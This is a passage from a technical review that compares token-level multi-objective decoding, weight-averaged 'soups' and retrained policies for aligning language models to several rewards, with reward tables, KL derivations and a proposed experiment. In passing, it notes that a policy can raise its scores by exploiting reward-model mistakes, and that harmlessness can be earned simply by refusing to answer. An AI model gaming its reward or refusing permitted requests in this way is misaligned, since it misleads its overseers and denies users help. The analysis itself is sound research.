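| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | −0.0018 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | −0.0030 |

Manujith and colleagues express the errors as percentages of the score, and the largest is 1.35%. However, the scores of all six trained models lie within 0.0041 of each other. As a share of this range, the error is 44% at λ = 2 and 73% at λ = 4. Below λ = 1 it is at most 7%, but the four models with β of 2,000 or more differ by only 0.0005, so almost any interpolation between them would have scored well.

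They also compare collections of images by measuring the distance between the distributions of their features. A specialist with β = 250, which had overfitted its reward, was 73.0 from the model trained at β = 2,000. Mixing it with the reference at λ = 0.125 reduced this to 50.7. For a specialist with β = 750, mixing reduced the distance only from 50.0 to 48.4. They don't report the distance between two sets of images from the same model, so some of the remaining distance may be sampling noise. They warn that a mixture's images can look different from the retrained model's even when the scores match closely.

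*Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related method produces images similar to those of retrained models at λ = 0.2, 1 and 2. The exact change to a denoising step depends on the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the images that could still result. The paper approximates this logarithm by the average of r/β, which makes the change proportional to 1/β and therefore easy to rescale. The difference between the two has the same form as the token-level error, log E[exp S] − E[S], and is small when the partly finished image already largely determines the reward.

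### From one specialist to two

Liu and colleagues derive a version of DeRa for several rewards but test only one reward at a time. Two specialists may disagree much more than a specialist and its reference. Suppose two rewards are exact opposites and both specialists stay fairly close to the reference. The specialists then move in opposite directions, so their log-probabilities differ from each other by twice as much as either's differ from the reference's. At the same mixing weights, the disagreement at each step is about four times as large, and the token-level error about sixteen times. If the rewards mostly agree, the specialists can be closer to each other than to the reference, and the error is smaller.

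The pattern of disagreement may also differ. Tuning a summariser probably changes many word choices slightly in every summary, so the disagreement is spread fairly evenly. Disagreement between a helpful and a harmless specialist may depend heavily on whether the response begins with a refusal. The summaries in the main tests were also short, so differences had little room to build up.

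## Two-reward frontiers: multi-objective decoding against retrained policies

The first comparisons of MOD with policies retrained on several rewards come from the paper that introduced MOD, which Shi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2024. The models, Llama-2-7B and Alpaca-7B, date from 2023 and are small by current standards. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) still runs MOD on two of the paper's three tasks with the same base models.

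| Task | Reference policy | Specialists | Rewards | Test prompts | MOD against retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit Summary | fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | PPO | summary quality, faithfulness | 2,000 | generally above MORLHF |
| Helpful Assistant | fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | PPO | each pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 2,000 | behind MORLHF on harmlessness against humour |
| Safety Alignment | Alpaca-7B | DPO | helpfulness, harmlessness | 200 | slightly behind MODPO |

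Shi and colleagues plot the Reddit Summary frontiers over eleven weightings. They report that MOD beats rewarded soups on the other two Helpful Assistant pairs, and they don't mention it lagging behind MORLHF there. On Safety Alignment, they average MODPO's results over three training seeds and call MOD much more convenient "despite a slight performance gap".

The evidence consists of plotted curves, with no table of MORLHF or MODPO scores. The 12.8% improvement in the abstract is over rewarded soups, not retraining. One can at least place the ends of the Helpful Assistant frontiers, because at weights of 1 and 0 MOD reduces to a specialist, and a table for the three-reward version of the task gives the specialists' scores:

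| Specialist | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 |
| Harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 |

Going from the helpful specialist to the harmless one lowers helpfulness by 2.7 points and raises harmlessness by 2.8. Going from the harmless specialist to the humorous one lowers harmlessness by only 1.2 points and raises humour by 1.0. The rewards therefore conflict least for harmlessness and humour, the only pair on which MOD reportedly trails MORLHF.

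### What each result implies about the shortfalls

If MOD scores higher than the retrained policy on the regularised objective, we learn only that it falls short of the optimum by less than the retrained policy does. If it scores lower, its shortfall is at least the difference between the two scores, so a loss is more informative than a win. Both inferences require the value of the full objective, but the frontiers show only rewards.

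On Reddit Summary, the retrained policies probably fell well short of their optimum. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, had run MORLHF on a similar pair of rewards with the same base model. They found that fine-tuning on summaries lowered the model's faithfulness score and that MORLHF, which starts from the fine-tuned model, had trouble raising it again. Their own method, which trains one model on responses labelled with their scores and then requests high scores in the prompt, reached a much better frontier. This shows that much higher rewards were available on this task than MORLHF reached, but it doesn't prove that MORLHF missed its optimum, because their method has no KL penalty tying it to the fine-tuned model.

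Shi and colleagues also trained their MORLHF policies only briefly, for 100 batches with the PPO settings of Yang and colleagues. They list three parallel workers running for 18 hours, apparently per model, which is at most 54 GPU hours. Yang and colleagues used 1,477 GPU hours for five MORLHF policies on the Helpful Assistant task, or about 295 each. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different hardware, but a MORLHF policy trained with less than a fifth of the computing time is a weak approximation of the optimum.

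On Helpful Assistant, harmlessness and humour conflict only mildly, so token-level error is a less obvious explanation for MOD's lag. Specialists for compatible rewards often agree more, which usually means less error. It is at least as likely that retraining works unusually well for this pair. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer. The humour score comes from a classifier that separates humorous from non-humorous text, and a change of style may be enough to raise it. If both rewards are easy to learn together, the retrained policy's shortfall is small, so the comparison reveals more of MOD's own shortfall.

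### The comparison closest to isolating token-level error

The Safety Alignment result deserves more weight than its brief mention suggests, because of how Shi and colleagues set up MODPO. MODPO needs a reward for the objective whose preference pairs it is not training on. They use the reward implied by the first specialist, β log(π₁/π_ref). Write Δ for the difference between the preferred and the rejected response. The MODPO loss for a pair is then

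$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{w_2}\, \Delta\!\left[ \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} - w_1 \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \right] \right)$$

while the second specialist minimises the ordinary DPO loss on the same pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta\, \Delta \log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \right)$$

The two losses are equal when

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = w_1 \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + w_2 \log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \text{constant}$$

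which is the sequence-level mixture of π₁ and π₂. So if both training runs fitted the pairs perfectly, MODPO would reach the sequence-level mixture of the very specialists that MOD combines, including their flaws. The flaws would cancel in the comparison, and any remaining gap would come from mixing token by token.

Real training doesn't get that far. With a limited number of pairs, the loss barely constrains the policy on most responses, so the result depends on where training starts and when it stops. The factor 1/w₂ also changes how fast MODPO learns at different weightings. Even so, this comparison has fewer unrelated sources of error than the PPO comparisons, and MOD does slightly worse than MODPO in it. This gap is consistent with a small token-level error but doesn't establish one.

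### Why a mixture can beat a retrained policy

No policy can beat the exact optimum on the regularised objective, but a token-level mixture can easily beat a policy that has not reached that optimum. One reason is that the mixture draws on more training. At equal weights on Reddit Summary, MOD combines two specialists trained for 100 batches each, whereas the MORLHF policy had 100 batches to learn both rewards.

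Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose training leaves a random error in each policy's log-probability for a response, with the same variance σ² in every run and no correlation between runs. When these errors are small, they make a single run diverge from the optimum by about n = σ²/2. At equal weights, the mixture averages two such errors, which halves the variance and hence the divergence. If e is the token-level error, then ignoring interactions between the two, the mixture diverges from the optimum by about e + n/2 and the retrained policy by n, so MOD is closer to the optimum whenever n is more than 2e. Training noise of 1.24 nats would therefore offset the token-level error of 0.62 nats that Hamidieh and colleagues estimate for two rewards, and that seems a modest amount of noise for a response of about a hundred tokens.

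Averaging helps most at equal weights. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the mixture keeps 82% of the noise variance. Averaging does not help with errors that both specialists share, such as those caused by stopping too early or by a fault in the reference policy.

Another difficulty with retraining on a sum of rewards is that early training mostly improves whichever reward is easier to improve, so a short run may end before making much progress on the other. A specialist avoids this because it trains on a single reward. Zhou and colleagues report signs of this problem in their comparison of MODPO with MORLHF. On safety, MORLHF was slightly better at harmlessness and MODPO generally better at helpfulness. In long-form question answering, MODPO's advantage was clearest when overall preference was paired with relevance or factuality. The researchers suspect that these two rewards, which take discrete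 values, add noise to the gradient when combined with a continuous one.

A frontier may not reveal this imbalance, because favouring the easier reward can move a point along the curve instead of below it.

### Rewards without the KL penalty

The missing KL measurement is the most serious weakness in these comparisons, and the three-reward scores on Helpful Assistant show how much it matters. The next table gives average weighted rewards calculated from the published scores. Its last column gives the expected average from choosing a specialist at random for each response, with the preference weights as probabilities.

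| Weights (helpful, harmless, humour) | Best single specialist | MOD | Randomly chosen specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| equal | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

In all ten weightings that Shi and colleagues tabulate for MOD, a specialist used alone gets a higher weighted reward than MOD, by 0.07 to 0.22. At equal weights, the humour specialist does so.

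The exact optimum could show the same pattern. Suppose the rewards of responses sampled from the reference policy follow a joint normal distribution. The optimum's weighted reward then equals the value in the last column exactly, so the best specialist always does at least as well, but the optimum has a lower penalty. With two independent rewards of variance 1, equal weights and β = 1, all three policies have the same weighted reward, but each specialist is 0.5 nats from the reference and the optimum is only 0.25. Real rewards aren't normally distributed, and greedy decoding is a further difference from this example, but it shows that a deficit in reward alone is weak evidence of MOD's distance from its target.

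At equal weights, MOD would match the humour specialist on the regularised objective only if its KL divergence from the reference policy were 0.22/β lower than the specialist's, or 2.2 nats lower if β were 0.1. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

The same ambiguity affects the two-reward frontiers. Conflicting rewards partly cancel in the weighted sum, so the optimum for the sum typically stays closer to the reference than the specialists do, and MOD tends to do the same. A retrained policy may move further, because many PPO implementations rescale the training signal to a standard spread. A fixed number of batches may then carry the policy about as far on the weighted reward as on a single reward, giving it higher rewards than MOD at a higher divergence. This might partly explain why MOD lags on harmlessness and humour, and counting the penalty could widen or narrow its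 lead on Reddit Summary. Zhou and colleagues measured both reward and divergence and saw a similar trade-off. With β = 0.5, MODPO's larger advantage over MORLHF on safety came with a slightly higher divergence.

Shi and colleagues did not measure the divergence, because greedy MOD has no sampling policy, and in their conference slides they ask whether one is needed at all. Sampling from the mixed logits, as Hamidieh and colleagues did, would make the measurement possible but would require one extra pass through the reference model.

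Even the greedy version has a divergence. A policy that always gives one response y to a prompt has

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$$

This number is much larger than for a sampled policy because removing all randomness adds to it. It would still allow a fair comparison between MOD and a retrained policy if both decoded greedily. Shi and colleagues instead print sample responses, which are enough to rule out gibberish but not to detect a difference of a few nats.

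### Scoring, decoding and the released code

In the two PPO tasks, the same reward models trained and scored the policies. This is suitable for testing how closely MOD approximates retraining, but it means that a policy can score higher by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. A policy trained on the sum of the rewards can learn exploits that raise both scores at once, which two policies trained separately may never learn. Rescoring the outputs with a second set of reward models would show how much of MORLHF's lead, or of MOD's, came from these exploits.

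In Safety Alignment, the DPO specialists learned from labelled pairs of responses, but two separate models scored the results, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Neither MOD nor MODPO was trained on those scores, so part of the gap between the two methods could reflect differences between the labels and the scoring models.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the plotted responses were greedy or sampled. It presents MOD as a greedy rule, but its listed setting of one beam is compatible with both, and for PPO it otherwise refers to the settings of Yang and colleagues. For the DPO experiments, the published code and the scores together suggest greedy decoding. Besides the usual KL penalty, these experiments use α-divergences, for which the mixing rule has an exponent of −1/α. The code leaves out the factor 1/α. This doesn't change which token scores highest, but with α = 0.3 it would make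 sampling equivalent to a temperature of 3.3, which normally produces nonsense. Yet on a further dataset, HelpSteer, MOD with α = 0.3 averaged 56.0, within the 54.6 to 57.2 range of its specialists.

If Safety Alignment also used greedy decoding, the comparison with MODPO is still relevant. A retrained model that matched the sequence-level mixture would have learned next-token probabilities that include the factor a, the expected agreement over the rest of the response. Its greedy choices would therefore account for later steps, unlike MOD's. But the comparison would cover only one response per prompt and would not measure the divergence between the two policies.

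Shi and colleagues also simplify decoding for the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which they use as an alternative penalty. They derive a separate mixing rule for it, but their code uses the geometric mean to avoid numerical problems and because they regard the two penalties as similar. For a token with probability 0.1 under the reference policy and 0.4 and 0.1 under two equally weighted specialists, the JSD rule gives 0.17 before normalisation, while the geometric mean gives 0.20. This substitution does not affect the comparison with retraining, because MODPO works only with the KL penalty. However, the JSD panel tests the geometric mean on specialists trained with the JSD penalty, not the rule derived for JSD.

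### Few prompts and few training runs

With one response per prompt and independent scores, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 0.06 standard deviations of the reward for 2,000 prompts and 0.20 for 200. Using the same prompts for both methods narrows these margins, depending on how strongly the scores correlate. On Safety Alignment, if single responses had a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin would be about 1 point, which could easily exceed a "slight" gap.

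If the specialists were optimal, a token-level error of 0.62 nats would lower the regularised objective by 0.062 units at β = 0.1. For a reward with a standard deviation of 1, that loss equals the margin of error with 2,000 prompts and is less than a third of the margin with 200. The error may not show up in the rewards at all, because Hamidieh and colleagues found almost the same average reward under both mixtures. These frontiers could therefore reveal a large failure of MOD, but not an error as small as direct measurement suggests.

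Differences between training runs may matter more than the choice of prompts. Each MORLHF policy comes from a separate run, so the MORLHF frontier should be uneven. Every MOD point in a two-reward comparison uses the same two specialists, so the MOD curve is smoother, but all its points depend on the same two runs. If one specialist happens to train well, the whole frontier rises, so eleven MOD points above MORLHF should not be counted as eleven independent successes. Shi and colleagues mention averaging over seeds only for MODPO.

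How a frontier is assembled can also introduce bias. Zhou and colleagues tested their models every tenth of an epoch and left out results that were not on any frontier. This makes the plots readable, but selecting the best of many noisy measurements favours methods with more checkpoints and more variable scores. Shi and colleagues avoid this for MODPO by averaging over seeds.

### An experiment that would isolate the error

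A better test would put three policies side by side: the token-level mixture, the sequence-level mixture of the same specialists, and a retrained policy. The gap then splits into two measurable parts:

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{retrained}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}) = \left[ J(\pi_{\mathrm{retrained}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}) \right] + \left[ J(\pi_{\mathrm{seq}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{tok}}) \right]$$

The first bracket compares the specialists' training errors with those of retraining, and the second is the shortfall from mixing token by token. With flawed specialists, the second bracket can be smaller than β times the token-level error, or negative, so the experiment should also report the token-level error in nats.

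The steps would be as follows.

1. Train the two specialists from one reference policy with the same β, and continue until the regularised objective stops rising. Repeat with several seeds.
2. Sample many responses per prompt from the token-level mixture, at temperature 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens. Record each response's rewards, its log-probabilities under the mixture and the reference, and S, the sum of its log z_t.
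3. Weight each response by exp S to estimate the rewards and divergence of the sequence-level mixture. Where the weights are too uneven, use sequential Monte Carlo with increasing numbers of particles. On short responses, add exact samples from rejection sampling to bound the error from above.
4. Train policies on the weighted reward at the same β, with several seeds, and check that doubling the training time changes little.
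5. Repeat the retraining at a few other values of β, plot weighted reward against divergence from the reference, and compare MOD with the retrained policies at equal divergence.

In the second step, the weights also give the sequence-level mixture's divergence from the reference, because the mixture's log-probability for a response is log π_tok + S − log Z. This requires generating more responses only if the sample is too small.

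The fourth step also provides a check on whether the retrained policy has converged. The optimum has the highest regularised objective of any policy, so a retrained policy that scores below MOD, or below either specialist on the same weighted reward, has not converged. On Reddit Summary, this check would show whether MOD led because PPO training was unfinished or because the policies differed in divergence.

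The fifth step removes the ambiguity about the penalty. At any β, no policy with the same divergence as the exact optimum can have a higher weighted reward. If MOD has a lower weighted reward than a retrained policy at that divergence, it therefore falls short of the optimum by at least the difference between them.

The experiment should cover summarisation and safety prompts to test whether an early decision to refuse increases the error. It should start with equal weights, because the error is usually largest there.

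The design of Hamidieh and colleagues already has most of these elements, but their models were small and had little training. Repeating their experiment with converged policies and the rewards from these three tasks would answer the question that the published frontiers leave open.

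## Weight interpolation as an indirect yardstick

Few experiments compare MOD with retrained policies, but rewarded soups allow an indirect comparison and are easy to add to an experiment because they need no training beyond the specialists'. If soups earn about the same rewards as retrained policies, and token-level mixtures earn about the same as soups, then the mixtures should also come close to retrained policies.

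The gap in average reward between a token-level mixture and a retrained policy can't exceed the sum of their gaps to the weight-interpolated model. But both gaps must be measured on the same task, with the same specialists, preference weights and penalty strength, and most published comparisons cover only one of them.

The KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose three policies choose between two responses and give the first response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The first policy's divergence from the second is 0.14 nats, and the second's from the third is 0.09, but the first's from the third is 0.51. The first policy could therefore be far from the third even if both intermediate divergences were small.

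### When the two kinds of mixing agree

A soup and a token-level mixture are identical if the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, and nearly identical if training has moved the parameters only a little. Rame and colleagues prove the second case with a Taylor expansion. Let h(θ) be a logit as a function of the network's parameters, and let θ_w = wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂ be the soup. Expanding both specialists' logits around θ_w makes the first-order terms cancel, and one further term of the expansion gives the leading difference:

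$$w\,h(\theta_1) + (1-w)\,h(\theta_2) - h(\theta_w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, w(1-w)\, d^{\top} H d, \qquad d = \theta_1 - \theta_2$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit, and the left side is the token-level mixture's logit minus the soup's. Halving the distance between the specialists cuts this difference to a quarter and the KL divergence between the mixture's and the soup's next-token distributions to about a sixteenth.

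For lightly tuned specialists, the token-level error also depends on the fourth power of the distance between them, so it shrinks at the same rate. The soup, the token-level mixture and the sequence-level mixture are therefore nearly the same when training has changed the specialists little. This expected agreement is poor evidence about specialists that training has changed more.

Rame and colleagues assume that each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and peaks at the specialist trained on it. If each reward falls off at its own constant rate in every direction, some soup maximizes the weighted reward, but its coefficients need not equal the preference weights. For example, when the first reward falls off twice as fast as the second and the preference weights are equal, the optimal coefficients are 2/3 and 1/3.

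If the rate varies by direction, one coefficient can't suit every parameter. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures along any parameter, and suppose each reward drops by Δ when the other specialist replaces its own. At equal preference weights, and if the parameters do not interact, their bound on the best soup's loss simplifies to

$$\frac{\Delta}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2$$

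which is 3% of Δ for M = 2 and 17% for M = 10. The same calculation works for the regularised objective, since the penalty is common to both specialists. A strong penalty adds the same curvature to both objectives and so brings M closer to 1. This is another reason to expect good results from soups of lightly tuned models.

### When they part

Real networks are not quadratic, and Theorem 2 of Shi and colleagues shows that sometimes no soup is optimal for the weighted reward. Their counterexample for the KL penalty is a two-layer network that chooses among three responses. Reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the other two, the reference policy is uniform, and β is 1. In specialist i, the first layer activates only unit i, and the second layer passes that unit's value to the logit of response i.

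Averaging the parameters with coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ shrinks both layers, so the logits become λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². With preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimum needs logits that rise in steps of 1/3. This requires coefficients that add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3), or about 1.39, but they must add up to 1. Mixing the specialists' logits gives the optimum exactly, because a single choice among three responses involves no later steps.

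In this example, though, a soup that uses the preference weights as its coefficients diverges from the optimum by only 0.005 nats. Its logits are 0, 0.11 and 0.44, while the optimum's are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The theorem shows that soups have no general guarantee, but it doesn't show that they usually do badly.

For other barrier penalties, the proof uses a network with one linear layer, where the soup and the geometric mean of the specialists are the same policy. The soup fails because a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine the specialists under those penalties, so this failure also applies to mixing logits with the KL rule.

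Shi and colleagues also construct a case where soups fail badly. A transformer's attention layers weight each token by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors, so reversing the signs of the matrices that produce both vectors leaves every product, and therefore the policy, unchanged. The researchers trained two T5-Large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, and reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of them. Across eleven weightings, soups and MOD performed comparably before the reversal, but soups lagged noticeably afterwards.

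If the two models' matrices were nearly equal before the reversal, a soup with weight w on the altered model has query and key matrices of about (1 − 2w) times the original size. Their products shrink by the square of this factor, to 36% at w = 0.2 and to almost nothing at equal weights, where the layer's attention hardly depends on the tokens' content. Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared starting point would not reverse signs like this, but the experiment shows that a soup depends on how a network's weights represent its policy, while MOD and the exact optimum depend only on the policy itself.

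Weight soups and MOD also behave differently under negative preference weights, even when no model has been tampered with. In the formula above, the factor w(1 − w) is at most 0.25 when w is between 0 and 1, but its absolute value is 2 at weights of (2, −1) and 6 at (3, −2). On the safety task, the soup's answer printed by Shi and colleagues is still fluent at (2, −1), but from (3, −2) onwards the soup repeats a single word. MOD's answers remain mostly readable up to (5, −4), and its harmlessness score falls from −8.26 to −14.88, which is the intended effect of a negative weight on safety.

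### Soups against retrained policies

Rame and colleagues provide most of the evidence for the first link. They use policies retrained on the weighted reward as their reference for the best attainable frontier and conclude that the two methods "usually perform similarly". Lower hypervolumes are better in the next table.

| Task | Rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | completeness, factuality | retraining ahead: 0.340 against 0.367 for soups |
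| Reddit summaries | completeness, factuality | soups slightly ahead: 1.176 against 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | equal: 0.140 each |
| Image captions | BLEU4, ROUGE | soups ahead |
| Image captions | BLEU1, METEOR | retraining ahead |
| Image generation | two aesthetic scores | soups ahead |
| Image generation | the same two and a safety score | retraining ahead |
| Simulated walking | speed, and speed minus a penalty for large actions | retraining slightly ahead at equal weights |

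Rame and colleagues find that soups do best, relative to retraining, when the rewards are similar. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all compare a caption's wording with captions written by people. BLEU4 and ROUGE have much in common, but training on METEOR worsens the other scores. For images, the safety score tends to be higher when image quality is lower, so it conflicts with the aesthetic scores. The researchers suggest that opposed rewards push the specialists' parameters too far apart for averaging to work well.

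Soups are least reliable as a substitute for retraining when rewards conflict. This is also when a check on MOD would be most useful, because conflicting rewards tend to increase the token-level error.

Soups sometimes outperform retraining. Rame and colleagues suspect this is because averaging parameters reduces the noise from individual training runs, much as averaging log-probabilities does for MOD.

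The text experiments used LLaMA-7B, trained with PPO and low-rank adapters. Only the two summarisation tasks have a full frontier of retrained policies. The technical question, film review and helpful assistant tasks each have one retrained policy, at equal weights, and the soups' frontier passes through its point. But both reward models in each of these tasks rate the general adequacy of an answer, so they conflict little. Responses were also only 16 to 32 tokens long, which leaves few steps for errors to build up.

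Equal performance can also mean that neither method achieved much. Rame and colleagues trained a model to locate objects in images, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. The model trained on all three rewards at once performed about as well as the starting model, and so did an equal average of the weights of three models trained on one reward each.

Equal hypervolumes also do not prove that a soup has reached the best frontier. On captions scored by BLEU1 and ROUGE, adding a policy retrained at equal weights as a third ingredient improved the soups' frontier, so soups of the two specialists alone had missed some better trade-offs.

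For captions, Rame and colleagues also varied the user's preference between BLEU1 and ROUGE and measured the reward at each setting. Soups were close to optimal whether their coefficients were set to the preference weights or chosen on held-out data. Soups also continued to perform well when the researchers doubled the length of training for captions and news summaries.

In a test on personalised assistants, *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the soup had a higher average win rate than the retrained policy when GPT-4 judged the answers, but a lower one when people did. If the ranking depends on the judge, the comparison can't establish which method is better. It also doesn't measure how far apart the two policies are.

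### Token-level mixtures against soups

The main numbers for the second link come from the three-reward version of the Helpful Assistant task. Shi and colleagues report that MOD improves on the soup by 12.8% at equal weights, with a weighted reward of 0.44 compared with 0.39. This percentage means little because the zero point of these rewards is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward would reduce the improvement to 3.6% without changing any policy's ranking.

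The individual rewards are more informative. The next table gives MOD's score minus the soup's for all ten weightings.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humour) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.29 | +0.17 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | −0.28 | +0.27 | +0.21 | +0.14 |
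| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.29 | +0.30 | +0.11 | +0.14 |
| equal | −0.34 | +0.28 | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | −0.33 | +0.27 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | −0.30 | +0.21 | +0.34 | +0.06 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.35 | +0.29 | +0.31 | −0.09 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.13 | +0.08 | +0.19 | −0.08 |

MOD has the higher weighted reward in seven of the ten cases. But at every weighting, the soup is more helpful, while MOD is more harmless and more humorous. The soup behaves as if the user had asked for more helpfulness, which explains why it has the higher weighted reward when helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 or 0.8.

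The two methods sometimes offer nearly the same trade-off at different weights. The soup with weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) scores 0.09, 0.58 and 0.66 on the three rewards, and MOD at equal weights scores 0.15, 0.50 and 0.67. At other points MOD is better. With weights of (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), MOD scores −0.19, 0.85 and 0.87, while the nearest soup in the published table has similar helpfulness and harmlessness but scores only 0.56 for humour.

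So a user who asks both methods for an equal balance gets two noticeably different assistants. At least one of them must differ from the policy that retraining at equal weights would give. The table doesn't include a retrained policy, so it can't show which.

Shi and colleagues used DPO on HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, to train three Mistral-7B specialists for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. They stopped training early, after three epochs, to test how well MOD works with imperfect specialists. Each score below is the equally weighted average of scores for helpfulness, complexity, verbosity, correctness and coherence.

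| Penalty during training | MOD | Soup | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 59.52 | 57.78 | 57.02 to 58.95 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 59.41 | 57.59 | 57.58 to 58.48 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 56.02 | 54.43 | 54.56 to 57.19 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 56.39 | 51.71 | 54.42 to 56.85 |

MOD leads in all four cases, by 1.6 to 4.7 points, but the soup is a doubtful yardstick here. For complexity and verbosity, it scores below all three specialists under all four penalties, even though two of them were trained to raise these scores. Rame and colleagues' case for soups requires a soup to score at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of its ingredients' scores. Where this condition fails, there is no reason to assume that the soup resembles a retrained policy, so MOD's lead over it is little evidence of how far MOD is from one.

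Liu and colleagues also found, using a single reward, that averaging parameters performed worse than combining models during decoding. They note that this agrees with the captioning experiment of Rame and colleagues, in which combining two networks' predictions scored higher than averaging their parameters.

### How much the chain proves

For captioning, Rame and colleagues compare soups with retrained policies and with combining the predictions of the same specialists. Soups and retrained policies have equal hypervolumes for BLEU1 and ROUGE, and combining predictions does better than a soup. Combining predictions therefore probably loses no reward compared with retraining on this task. But captions are short, and the published training settings list no KL penalty. It is also unclear whether the experiment averaged logits, as MOD does, or probabilities, which would give an arithmetic mean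 instead of a geometric one.

For language models, Shi and colleagues included MOD, soups and retrained policies in their two-reward experiments, so MOD can be compared with retraining directly rather than through soups. The closest match between separate papers is Reddit summarisation, where Rame and colleagues used the same two reward models and collection of posts as Shi and colleagues, but a different base model and training. Rame and colleagues found soups slightly ahead of retraining, while Shi and colleagues found MOD generally ahead of both. The indirect comparison therefore adds only some independent support to the direct one.

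On the three-reward assistant task, using the soup to compare MOD with retraining leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. Even if the soup matched a retrained policy at every weighting, MOD could still differ from that policy by up to 0.35 in helpfulness, which is 13% of the difference between the helpful and the harmless specialist, and by up to 0.17 in weighted reward. Any gap between the soup and retraining would widen both margins, and no one has published that gap for these three rewards.

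The indirect comparison can't detect token-level errors of the size measured so far. For two rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues estimated an error of about 0.0065 nats per token. At that rate, a 32-token summary would accumulate roughly 0.2 nats. With the KL coefficient of 0.05 that Rame and colleagues used for summaries, this would lower the regularised objective by about 0.01 units of reward if the specialists were optimal. Differences between training runs could easily hide such a loss.

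The chain also has the usual limitation of reward plots, which don't show how far a policy has diverged from the reference policy. This is easy to measure for a soup because it is a single network, so one can sample from it and compute its divergence exactly as for a retrained policy. Rame and colleagues instead checked the quality of the news summaries by computing their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, under two other language models. The perplexity moved smoothly from one specialist's value to the other's, which suggests that the soups stayed fluent but does not show whether they had the same KL penalty as the retrained policies at the same rewards.

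## Later tests of multi-objective decoding by other groups

Other groups have since used MOD as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it well. Of the three tests described here, only *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compares MOD with policies retrained for each weighting of the reward. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for a related mixture, in which reward-guiding models steer an untuned base model. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of mixture but compares them with a single model that takes the preference weights as input.

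| Study | Base model | Rewards | What is mixed | Weightings | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleton and colleagues | Llama-2-7B and 13B | pairs of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour; summary quality and faithfulness | PPO specialists | 6 per pair | average rewards, judge's win rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | helpfulness, harmlessness | base model and two guiding models | a range | GPT-4 win rate |
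| Lin and colleagues, safety | Alpaca-7B | helpfulness, harmlessness | DPO specialists | 11 | hypervolume, mean weighted reward |
| Lin and colleagues, assistant | Llama-2-7B-Chat | helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | base model and three 1.1B guiding models | 36 | hypervolume, mean weighted reward |

Some related methods combine objectives during decoding without mixing logits, so they can't test MOD's approximation. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, sample several blocks of text and keep the best one under worst-case weights. Chakraborty and colleagues switch between models. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2024) includes an ensemble of one model under several prompts, but its formula takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

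### MOD beside policies retrained for each weighting

Carleton and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on 10,000 prompts per dataset, at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for each pair of rewards. MOD uses the policies at 0 and 1 as its specialists, which leaves four retrained policies per pair to compare it with. They sampled three responses to each of 100 test prompts, with at most 128 tokens for assistant answers and 48 for summaries.

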